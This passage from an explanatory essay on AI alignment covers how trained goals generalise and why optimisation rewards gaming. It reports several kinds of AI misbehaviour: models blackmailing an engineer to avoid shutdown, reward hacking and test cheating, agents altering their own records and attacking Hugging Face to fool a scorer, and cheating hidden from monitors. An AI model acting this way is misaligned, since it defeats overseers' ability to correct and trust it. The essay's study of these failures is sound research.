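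The machine then finds a variable, *v*, that no doctor has measured. It is a pattern in the blood that reflects how the body divides its energy between present comfort and long-term repair. One drug lowers *v*, which makes patients feel wonderful but shortens their lives by years. Another raises *v*, which adds years that patients spend tired and in pain. The hospital's usual tests don't detect *v*.

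| Treatment | Symptoms | Lifespan | Tests | Score if health means feeling well | Score if health means living long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic (past case) | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong drug (past case) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lower *v* (new) | +3 | −3 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Raise *v* (new) | −3 | +3 | 0 | −3 | +3 |

Both readings of "healthy" match the doctors' scores in every past case, yet they recommend opposite drugs. Any mixture of them fits equally well. Suppose the machine scores health as

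*H* = *aS* + *bL* + *cR*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

When *S*, *L* and *R* are equal, *H* is the same whatever the weights are. For the new drugs, lowering *v* scores 3*a* − 3*b* and raising it scores 3*b* − 3*a*, so the machine will lower *v* whenever *a* is larger than *b*. The past cases contain no information about which is larger, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't add any.

The machine has accurate information about what the drugs do, but not about what the doctors meant, which they may never have decided. The doctors could still help in this example, because people already understand the choice between comfort and a long life, and a patient could say which she prefers. But the machine would have to detect that the question was open. If training happened to leave it with one set of weights, it would prescribe the drug with complete confidence.

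### When the old concept refers to nothing

A goal may also turn out to be about something that doesn't exist. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark imagined an AI told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it develops a complete scientific account of human beings and finds no souls in it. Tegmark thought the same could happen to a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

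If instrumental convergence holds, an advanced AI would try to keep its final goals unchanged. Tegmark saw a conflict between keeping goals unchanged and the AI's reasons to learn. As the AI improved its model of the world, it might find that its goal was undefined, and it would then be unclear what keeping the goal meant.

He also worried that a machine that understood where its goal came from might stop caring about it. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but they use contraceptives because they feel loyal to their own desires and find the purpose behind those desires rather banal. This comparison is less convincing, because people who use contraceptives are still acting on the desires they have. A machine that did likewise would be dangerous only if training had given it a goal other than the intended one.

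According to Tegmark, the only goals sure to stay well defined as a machine gets smarter are physical quantities such as energy, entropy or the computing capacity of the universe. None of these goals would protect people, because people aren't the arrangement of matter that maximises any of them. But this is a very high standard for a definition, since hospitals treat patients without defining health in terms of particles. Tegmark accepted that a goal with a limited time span and a familiar context, such as driving to an address, can be clear enough, so his argument applies mainly to a machine that has the whole future to arrange.

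### Translating a goal between two models

Peter de Blanc tried to turn the problem into one a program could solve. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), he considered an agent that models the world using only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the agent must translate its goal before it can evaluate it. A goal defined only by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem because the definition of those inputs doesn't change. De Blanc rejected this solution because the signal is only a proxy for what people want done in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

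His procedure applies to models with a finite list of states. Call the old model *O*₀ and the new one *O*₁. In each model, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability that action *x* will lead from any state to any other, and a table *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The goal is a function *U*₀ that assigns a value to every old state. To value a new state, the agent needs to know which old states it corresponds to. A third table, φ, gives the answer as probabilities, and the translated goal is then an average:

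*U*₁(new state *s*) = sum over old states *t* of φ(*t*, *s*) × *U*₀(*t*)

The difficulty lies in choosing φ. De Blanc wanted each model to be able to simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into old states, let the old model predict what an action will do, and translate the result back with a second table, φ⁻¹ (which need not be an exact inverse). This should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), which is zero when the forecast *Q* matches the true probabilities *P* and grows when *Q* gives little chance to things that are likely under *P*. The program looks for the tables that minimise

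Σₓ [ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

(The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because his printed formula multiplies in an extra table that doesn't fit.)

De Blanc tested his method on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and detects only whether it's at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Its model is then replaced with one that has five squares. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points. The best result matched the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps its full value and the other squares get none, as most people would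 expect.

Now suppose the goal had been to stand on the second square. The same table gives the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of 0.503, so the agent would treat the middle as about half a success. But the middle square is worth nothing if the person who set the goal meant "one step from the left wall", and it is a borderline case if she meant "left of centre, but away from the wall". Neither model includes her reasons, so the procedure can't determine which she meant.

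De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, and the calculation becomes unmanageable for large models. The corridor example shows a more basic limit, which is that the method matches states by what they predict, while a goal depends on what people care about. In the hospital example, the method would split the state "feels well, will die early" between the old states "healthy" and "unhealthy" in whatever proportion best preserved the forecasts, and there is no reason to think patients would agree with that proportion.

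A later definition is stricter but has the same gap. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents an ontology as a list of features, λ, that describes any course of events ξ. A linear translation Ψ from another list λ̂ must satisfy

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ

so each feature in one list is a fixed weighted sum of the features in the other. The hospital's formula for *H* is a sum of this kind. If the equation had to hold for every possible patient, there would be only one correct set of weights, but past patients can't reveal which set that is.

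De Blanc suggested studying how people handle such crises, since people have them too. Until the mid-20th century, a dying person's heart, lungs and brain stopped within minutes of one another, so doctors rarely had to say which of them determined death. Ventilators then allowed the heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Research on earlier deaths could not have settled whether these patients were dead. Most countries eventually decided that they were, after long arguments among doctors, lawyers and clergy, but some religious groups still disagree.

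### What human values refer to

De Blanc's agent had to translate its own goal, but an assistant that serves someone else has to start from a goal in that person's head. John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*.

People's values mostly concern things they infer and can't directly observe. A woman whose brother disappeared ten years ago wants him to be alive and happy, though she may never find out whether he is. She cares about him, not about her beliefs about him, so a machine that forged cheerful letters from him would not give her what she wants.

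A machine that learned only from people's reactions could easily miss what they care about. Wentworth imagined an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give a low rank to any world with a mass grave on the news, but they don't notice killings the pictures don't show. The AI may then learn that people prefer massacres to go unreported. Asking people to rank its actions instead would help only partly, because they can't foresee all the consequences and may lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a medieval farmer would have with genetic engineering.

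A machine that uses a person's model of the world will make her mistakes, but its own model may not contain the things she cares about. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. He defined the pointers problem as finding out which things in the world, if any, a person's concepts correspond to, in a form that a machine could take as its goal. He considered it the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI, except for AI that only imitates people.

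Some concepts, such as "tree", should carry over easily. Any observer, however strange, would notice that trees exist, because examining one tree tells you a lot about the next. "Healthy" seems to fall between "tree" and "ghost", because it refers to a real cluster of facts about bodies, but its boundary depends partly on what people want from their bodies.

### Humans in the service of ants

Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could imagine. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter written as memoirs by humans whose purpose is to serve ants. He assumes that the humans' training worked, so they sincerely do what it taught them.

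In one memoir, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, which is good for ants. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them next to ant colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters harm the ants. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans at all, but they can't object because they have no concept of a farm.

More careful instructions lead to other failures. When humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, they steer infected ants away from the colony during a fungal epidemic but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. When humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infectious disease. Conitzer compares this case with Bengio's Scientist AI. In another memoir the Ant Hill is sacred, so the humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it and leave the ants unchanged,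 though the ants might have liked to spread to other planets.

The last group of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything. A council debates this and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light, so that time slows for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

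The analogy assumes a huge gap between the two minds, and nobody knows whether such a gap will exist between machines and people. People have language and can learn a great deal, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero. Conitzer discusses several ways the analogy might fail. For example, AI might end up only somewhat smarter than people, who could still weigh in on its decisions with effort and help. He finds it hard to be confident about this, and thinks it more realistic that AI will far surpass people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and remain worse in others.

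But the ants' dilemma can also arise when the gap is smaller. If the hospital allows only treatments its doctors understand, patients lose whatever good *v* could do them. If it also allows treatments they don't understand, the doctors have to trust that the machine interprets "healthy" in a way their patients would accept.

### Generalisation

In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of AI alignment. He argues that as machines get smarter, they work with higher-level concepts and in settings less like their training, and the values they learned may not extend to either. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to accomplish the task it was set) from value alignment (whether it acts reasonably on broad principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict). The hospital's machine could have goal alignment and still need value alignment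 to decide what to do about *v*.

Pachocki sees weaknesses in both of the usual ways to train values. Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written standard, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. They can also build on what the model learned from text, for example by adding documents that describe a well-behaved AI. But enough later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the objective. He adds that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

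His main example is the attack on Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against tricking people into helping them, but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had been taught, so their values carried over only partly. This is good evidence that trained values can fail in a new setting, but weak evidence about the effect of changes in a machine's concepts, because "breaking into someone else's computer" is an ordinary human concept that the agents presumably understood.

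### The case that the goal would survive

There are good reasons to expect less trouble than these arguments suggest. De Blanc's agent discarded its old model of the world, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can keep its old concepts when it acquires a new one. It could represent *v* and also predict fairly well what doctors would say about *v* if someone explained it to them, and that prediction is already a translation of sorts. Lomasov and colleagues found that a chess network's deeper layers drifted away from human concepts, but a chess network can play without communicating with people, while a language model needs human concepts for its task.

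A machine may also be able to predict people's unseen values from the limited sample they reveal. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this task the value generalization problem and argues that human values have a structure that helps. For example, if a man wants to be able to walk mainly to visit his friends, a machine can infer that he would value a lift to their house, even if he has never asked for one.

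When a case is still unclear, a machine whose goal is to give patients what they want has a reason to ask them, like the robot in the off-switch game.

Today's assistants also tend to interpret instructions sensibly. Someone who asks one to remove the duplicates from her photo album doesn't need to tell it to keep one copy of each picture. Older warnings about machines that take every wish literally don't describe these systems very well.

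These arguments are strong where people could understand the new variable if told about it. They are weaker where people couldn't, because the machine then can't ask a question they would understand, and human writing contains nothing about the choice. Before ventilators, for example, no book settled whether a person with a beating heart and a dead brain was alive. A machine could extend a concept to such cases by imitating how people argue about them, which may be as good a method as anyone has. Even if a machine understands what people mean, whether it acts on that understanding depends on its training.

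### Tests of trained values in unfamiliar settings

Researchers have recently begun to test how far models' trained values generalize to new situations. People can describe these situations in ordinary words, so they pose an easier problem than a change in the model's concepts.

The closest match to the hospital example is an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on identical conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences fit a liking for either affordable things or American things. Before this training, the researchers had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American culture. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion,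 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. So the same examples can lead to different values, and developers can influence which values a model learns if they know beforehand which interpretations to distinguish. This method would not have worked at the hospital, because nobody there could have written a document about *v*.

In tests of AI agents that Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) largely attributes this behaviour in Claude 4 to gaps in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. The values Claude learned from chat didn't carry over well to a situation where it read email and acted on its own.

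Kutasov's team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in scenarios that closely resembled the test, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, worked equally well despite looking nothing like the test. Training on the scenarios that resembled the test also failed to improve the model's behaviour in separate audits, so a developer who relied on the test would have thought the model safer than it was.

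Li and colleagues got similar results with other models. When they combined documents about the intended values with conversations that demonstrated them, misbehaviour in agent scenarios fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. Some models trained on rules without reasons twisted the rules to justify harmful actions, but this was much rarer when reasons were added. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) offers an explanation based on the persona selection model: a statement such as "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the assistant's whole character, while a rule about what to do in a certain situation applies only to that situation.

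But the effects of this kind of training don't always extend to situations unlike the training documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment from March 2026 in which one copy of a model was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The copies gave clearly different answers to questions that resembled the documents. The difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and agent tasks, where the copy trained on documents about bad AIs sometimes behaved better. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary. They don't necessarily contradict the Li team's results, because OpenAI deliberately left out any later training in good behaviour.

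It's also hard to predict which other values will change when developers train one. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and trained separate copies of four models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then measured how often each copy acted on the other values when two values conflicted. If *a* is how often the original model chose a value and *a*′ is how often the retrained copy did, the effect is

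*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) when *a*′ is at least *a*, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* when it is smaller

For instance, if training in honesty raised the rate at which a model chose fairness from 40% to 55%, *G* would be 0.15/0.6, or 0.25. The team tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Similarity between the models' internal activations when they applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. People who write such constitutions therefore can't tell from the words alone what a model will learn from them.

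Liu and colleagues also found that different models arrange the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84 between models. This agreement is reassuring only if people arrange the values that way too, and the study compared models only with one another. The low score for written descriptions suggests that readers would expect a different arrangement.

Later training can also undo values that had seemed well established. Kutasov's team found that their improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but this training rewarded harmless behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger taught a model a constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules, either by answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems or by cheating on coding tasks. It learned both easily, and learned to answer the harmful requests only slightly more slowly than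 a model that hadn't been taught the constitution. It also produced more strained justifications for its harmful answers, and on some tasks its cheating was harder for monitors to catch. Giving it reasons for the rules made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

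## Why would a search for patterns favour uses that people would reject?

Developers train programs to achieve a high score because a computer can calculate scores millions of times, while people can't judge every result. The score only approximates what people want, so some options score better than they deserve. A search that keeps the highest scorers tends to select these options, so it can reward cheating even though developers rarely mean it to. Whether this ruins the result depends mostly on how large the errors in the score can get.

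### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a bakery chain has a program that invents bread recipes, and it keeps the recipe that gets the highest score from a tasting panel. Let *V* be how much customers would really enjoy a recipe and *E* the panel's error, so the score is *P* = *V* + *E*. Both follow a bell curve around zero, and they are independent. *V* has a variance of 1 and *E* has a variance of *s*. For a recipe that scores *p*,

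expected *V* = *p* / (1 + *s*)

The fraction 1/(1 + *s*) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between recipes. If *s* is 1, that share is half, so a recipe that scores 2 has an expected value of 1.

The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. When *s* is 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner scores about 3.5 and has an expected value of about 1.8. With a million recipes, the winner scores about 6.9 and has an expected value of about 3.4. The winner's expected value falls further below its score as the search widens, but customers still get better bread.

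A very poor score only slows this down. If *s* is 99, so that 99% of the variation in the score is error, the best of a million recipes still has an expected value of about 0.5.

### When a wider search makes things worse

All of this assumes that errors follow a bell curve, under which enormous errors practically never happen. Suppose that one recipe in 10,000 also triggers a bug in the software that adds up the panel's marks. The bug adds between 100 and 10,000 points to the recipe's score without improving its taste.

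| Recipes tried | Expected value of the winner without the bug | Expected value of the winner with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0 |

A search of 100 recipes will probably not trigger the bug. With 10,000 recipes, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers it and wins. With a million, about 100 recipes trigger it, and the one that gains the most points from it wins. The bakery then has a record score, but its customers get bread no better than a randomly picked recipe would make.

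The bug is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, where the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what such errors do to language models. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Developers often train a reward model to imitate people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. To stop the language model from scoring well through the reward model's mistakes, they subtract a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

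Kwa and his co-authors proved that loosening the penalty can make the best-scoring model arbitrarily useful if the errors in the reward are light-tailed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original.

An example shows how a model could get past the penalty. Suppose the chance that the original model produces an answer with a reward above *R* is 1/*R*², which is a heavy tail. Answers with a reward of a million then turn up about once in a trillion. If training makes the model give such an answer once in a thousand times, its average reward rises by about 1,000. The other 999 answers stay the same, so users are no better off. The penalty is only

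0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.000000000001) ≈ 0.02

If rewards followed a bell curve, an answer with that reward would have been so rare to begin with that the penalty for the same change would be about 500 million.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found that the errors looked light-tailed. But they expect that future sources of reward could have heavy tails, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

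### Which kind of error do hidden patterns have?

There is a good argument that patterns made of many faint cues are the harmless case. If a program adds up a thousand independent cues, their errors mostly cancel out, and the total error roughly follows a bell curve. The late-parcel program from the beginning would then behave like the tasting panel without the bug, and being hard to follow would not make its forecasts more dangerous.

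The argument is weaker for a system that searches for actions, because a wide search reaches options unlike anything in the training data, where the cues' errors may no longer be independent. The faint image features that Ilyas and colleagues studied predict well on ordinary photographs, but an opponent can push thousands of them in the same direction at once. A program that searches for the highest score does much the same thing to its own scorer, even with no opponent involved. Many scores also have a maximum, such as 100% of tests passed, which rules out a heavy tail in the strict sense. But this limit helps little if a bug earns the full 100%, because no legitimate answer can score higher.

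The type of error seems to depend more on how far the search strays from familiar cases than on whether people can understand the pattern. The evidence for light tails comes from reward models and may not carry over to the simulated workplaces where developers train agents.

Hidden patterns do make cheating harder to catch. Suppose a search produces 155 options with top scores, of which 100 are honest, 50 cheat in ways a reviewer would spot and 5 cheat in ways she wouldn't. If she rejects the 50, the share of cheats falls from 35% to 5%, which is clearly worth doing. But she can't see any of the cheats that remain, and if developers train the next model on her verdicts, they will reward that kind of cheating.

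The bakery example also assumed that the panel's errors were unrelated to the recipes' real value. But a score often leaves out something people care about, and the highest-scoring options may be the ones that do worst on it. Dharna and colleagues describe how DeepMind trained a program to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor in Lausanne. The program held the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed physicists who had thought this impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under heavy mechanical strain, and the physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again. Nobody had thought to include the strain in the score because no engineer would have tried the strategy.

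### Physics that the designers had left out

Long before language models, searches were finding regularities their designers had not considered. Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit on a chip whose wiring software can set. A program generated many wirings, tried each on the real chip, kept those that did best, and combined and altered them to make the next generation.

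The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any external components, according to a short account in Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021). After thousands of generations, evolution produced one that could, using a grid of ten by ten cells on the chip. Some of these cells had no path to the working part of the circuit, yet the circuit did worse if Thompson held them at a constant value. The circuit apparently relied on physical effects in the silicon that engineers normally suppress or ignore. Later analysis answered some questions about the circuit but didn't fully explain how it worked.

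Nobody would object to this use of an unexplained pattern, because Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell the tones apart and got one. He had also deliberately let evolution go beyond conventional design. But a circuit that depends on such effects may fail on another chip or at another temperature, and it's hard to predict when.

A similar search went wrong six years later. As Dharna and colleagues recount, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set its frequency. The score rewarded any output, then a frequency of 25 kHz, then steadiness. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory.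 Those signals stayed steady enough to score well over the two thousandths of a second that the test sampled.

Both experiments tested circuits on real hardware and found physical effects that nobody had planned for, but only Thompson's score measured what the experimenter wanted, which was a circuit that reliably told tones apart. Bird and Layzell wanted an oscillator, and a circuit could satisfy their test without being one.

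### A photograph hidden in a map

A network that translates pictures can evade the purpose of its task even more neatly. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that turns aerial photographs into street maps and back again. Training rewarded it for producing realistic maps and for turning each map back into a photograph that matched the original. The second requirement was supposed to make it learn what the photographs showed, so that a building in the photograph would become a building on the map and then a building in the photograph again.

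A street map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so the network could not have restored every detail from an ordinary map. It had encoded the details in the map as faint variations in colour that people can't see. In one example, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed a plain grey patch there, but the restored photograph had all the dots in the right places.

A map has room for this. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Each number can carry one bit by going up or down by one step in 255, which is too small a change to notice. The whole picture can therefore carry about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a decent compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

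The trick satisfied both halves of the score but defeated the purpose of the second. It also made the system easy to fool, because anyone who alters the faint signal can change the photograph the system produces.

### Three gamed objectives

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 stories of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, including the radio, the reactor and the hidden photograph. Three others show how searches exploit a game's scoring system, a human judge and a program that checks for success.

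In *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game, players get points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI used the points as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored on average 20% more than human players.

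Replacing the points with human judges didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, a program had to learn to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. Judges watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in each pair that looked closer to success, and the program learned from their choices. It learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. The judges saw the scene from a single angle and couldn't tell the difference. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that helped them judge depth.

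The third story comes from *NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987. Klissarov and colleagues set a program the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. To encourage exploration, they also rewarded whatever a language model judged to look like progress. Earlier methods had often failed to reach the Oracle, but the new program succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers then looked at how it played and found that it never left the first level. Instead, it killed and ate a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations in the game. These make monsters seem to change shape at every step, and eventually one next to the player looked like the Oracle. The software that checked for success counted this as finding her.

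Earlier programs had never found this loophole. Klissarov's team suspected that theirs did because the language model's guidance made it better at exploring, and so more likely to reach rare parts of the game. As in the bakery example, the fault was already there, and a better search found it.

### What the collection can't show

These stories don't reveal how often such things happen. Dharna and her or his colleagues aren't at fault for that.

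They set out to record what had happened, not how often it happened. They asked on social media and among their own contacts for cases where AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached people who had told them good stories before, sometimes over drinks at a conference. Sixteen of the 26 accounts are new, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. The collection leaves out the thousands of training runs in which a program did what its designers expected.

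The collection is still good evidence that such failures occur with many kinds of search, because the people who ran the experiments describe them first-hand. It also corrects some exaggerations. A researcher suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4 hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and carried out the model's instructions by hand, but news reports in 2023 presented the model as having hired someone on its own initiative. The model did come up with its own lie, that it had a vision impairment.

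### Scores that nobody could read

Tests with a known number of attempts give a better idea of how common cheating is, and by 2026 it was common enough to spoil measurements. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools.

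METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

The estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of Sol. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

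The openness of Sol's misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, the reviewer who rejected 50 visible cheats can't tell from a clean record whether the cheating has stopped or only become harder to see.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

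The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also began with a score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the motive from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

In an OpenAI test, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. While looking for ways to cheat, the agents whose tasks turned out to be impossible discovered that they could communicate.

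Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking in. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way, so they put most of their effort into fooling it, for example by swapping the target for an easier one or altering their own records. According to METR, the attack grew out of this effort, and its main aim was to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part, although their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

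As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat, and the flags the agents already had would have passed. Their cheating had become far more elaborate because they expected that check. This is a single incident, but it suggests that a stricter scorer can redirect a search towards defeating the scorer.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, and nobody knows how many of the others would have used it if they had found it.

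According to The Decoder, METR had already recorded 44 similar incidents in which large AI companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results.

### Can developers reduce it?

Developers can train models to cheat less, at least in ways they already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents worked on one kind at a time. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

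For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five tests at once. On each test, Chen's team measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model goes from 0.4 to 0.7 and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The team combined these fractions across tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third gets zero. An ordinary average would give it 0.6.

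For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a further test that the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the misbehaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

The bakery example helps explain why several tests work better than one. If four panels make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the error in their average has a variance of 0.25. The top-scoring recipe out of a million then has an expected value of about 4.35, up from 3.4 with one panel. A bug that fools one panel is also unlikely to fool all four. But adding more tests doesn't help if they all miss the same flaw.

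The agents searching for ways to reduce cheating sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code.

The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of about 150. Chen's team acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would still put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above average.

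*Reward hacking* in these experiments means the kinds that existing tests can detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much other safety research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could then make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe model even if no agent intended harm. The two papers are compatible, since Chen and colleagues chose failures that people can already measure. But existing tests would not detect a cheat that relies on a pattern nobody has noticed.

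### Could people understand the patterns afterwards?

In nearly all of these cases, people could say afterwards what the system had done, often within a few minutes. Anyone who watches the boat can see it going in circles. A second camera would have shown what the robot hand was doing, and the *NetHack* team only had to look at some games. The attack on Hugging Face involved an enormous volume of messages, but investigators could still state its motive in a sentence. By the grades used so far, these were patterns that people had missed.

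People have also come to understand harder cases. Mario Krenn once gave Melvin, his program for designing optics experiments, equipment that he thought could entangle photons in at most nine dimensions, but it found a way to get ten. He and his supervisor discussed the result for several days before they saw that Melvin had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had never heard of.

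The hidden photograph is less clear-cut. People know that the network hides details in the map and can show where, but only the network that restores the photograph can read the dots from the grey patch. In this respect, the photograph resembles the number lists that passed on a liking for owls.

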